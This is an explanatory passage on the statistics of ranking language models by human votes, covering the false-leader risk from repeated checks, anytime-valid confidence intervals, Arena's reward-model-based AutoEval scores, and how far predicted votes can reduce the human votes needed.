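These vote counts assume one planned check of the result. Checking repeatedly as votes come in makes a false leader more likely. If someone tests two equally good models at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of votes, the chance that at least one test shows a false leader is about 19%. With 20 batches, it is about 25%. Stopping as soon as a leader appears also prevents later votes that might have corrected the error.

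If a site plans five evenly spaced interim results, making each margin of error about 23% wider keeps the overall chance of naming a false leader at 5%.

To allow unlimited checks of the results, Khosravi and Huo use an imaginary gambler who bets on model A to outscore model B. If A isn't better, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, however often anyone checks the balance. In the simulation where ordinary methods often ranked equal models wrongly, this approach did so in 1.6% of runs.

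The price is a wider interval. If s is now the standard error of the gap, the ordinary margin is 1.96 × s, and a standard margin that holds at every moment is

s × √[(1 + r/n) × ln((1 + n/r) / 0.05²)]

Here r is a number chosen before voting starts. If r is about an eighth of the planned vote count, the margin at that count is about 55% wider than the ordinary one. It is nearly twice as wide as the ordinary margin at a tenth of the planned count, and about 66% wider at ten times the planned count. A 7-point margin on the gap then requires about 22,700 direct battles instead of 9,500, but a site can stop much earlier if the true gap is large.

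Khosravi and Huo report a smaller penalty for checking results more than once. On five of six tests with a fixed set of questions, their method confirmed about as many differences halfway through as the strongest single-look method. At earlier planned looks, the single-look methods confirmed more. Khosravi and Huo's method is strong partly because it uses the number of questions remaining, but a stream of votes has no fixed end.

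*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, by Gu and colleagues, develops a version for battles. It schedules battles like a tournament, concentrating on models that are hard to tell apart. Its guarantee holds even though earlier results influence which models meet.

### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

Arena has also tried to produce scores before enough people have voted. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which relies on a reward model, an AI system that gives an answer to a prompt a single number. Arena trained it on millions of past votes so that the answers people preferred would get higher numbers. To score a new chatbot, AutoEval

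1. takes real prompts and pairs of answers from the site,
2. has the new chatbot answer the same prompts, replacing one answer in each pair,
3. turns the difference between the two answers' numbers into a predicted chance of winning, and
4. adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other chatbots and fits the scores as usual.

This takes under an hour. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

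To test the reward model, Arena trained it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and then used it to score models released afterwards. The correlation between the predicted and the later human rankings was above 0.98, and most predicted scores were well within the human scores' confidence intervals. This is strong evidence that AutoEval can place a new model in roughly the right part of the table.

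The correlation Arena reports is weak evidence of which model is first. Arena doesn't specify the type of correlation, but suppose it is Spearman's, which compares each model's place in two lists. With 40 models, reversing the order of the top eight in one list would still give a correlation of 0.984 if the lists were otherwise identical. The figure depends mostly on the large differences between strong and weak models.

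Arena's results for pairs of models are more useful here. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. Arena doesn't report AutoEval's accuracy for smaller gaps, such as Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon. It describes models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable even with human votes.

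Generating more predicted votes wouldn't solve this. If the reward model slightly overrates one chatbot's style, it will do so on every prompt, and a million predictions will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Detecting the error requires human votes on the new chatbot.

Methods such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* can still use predictions to reduce the number of human votes needed. The reduction depends on how well the predictions match individual votes. At a correlation of 0.4, even unlimited predictions would cut the human votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap by only 16%, from 19,300 direct battles to about 16,200.
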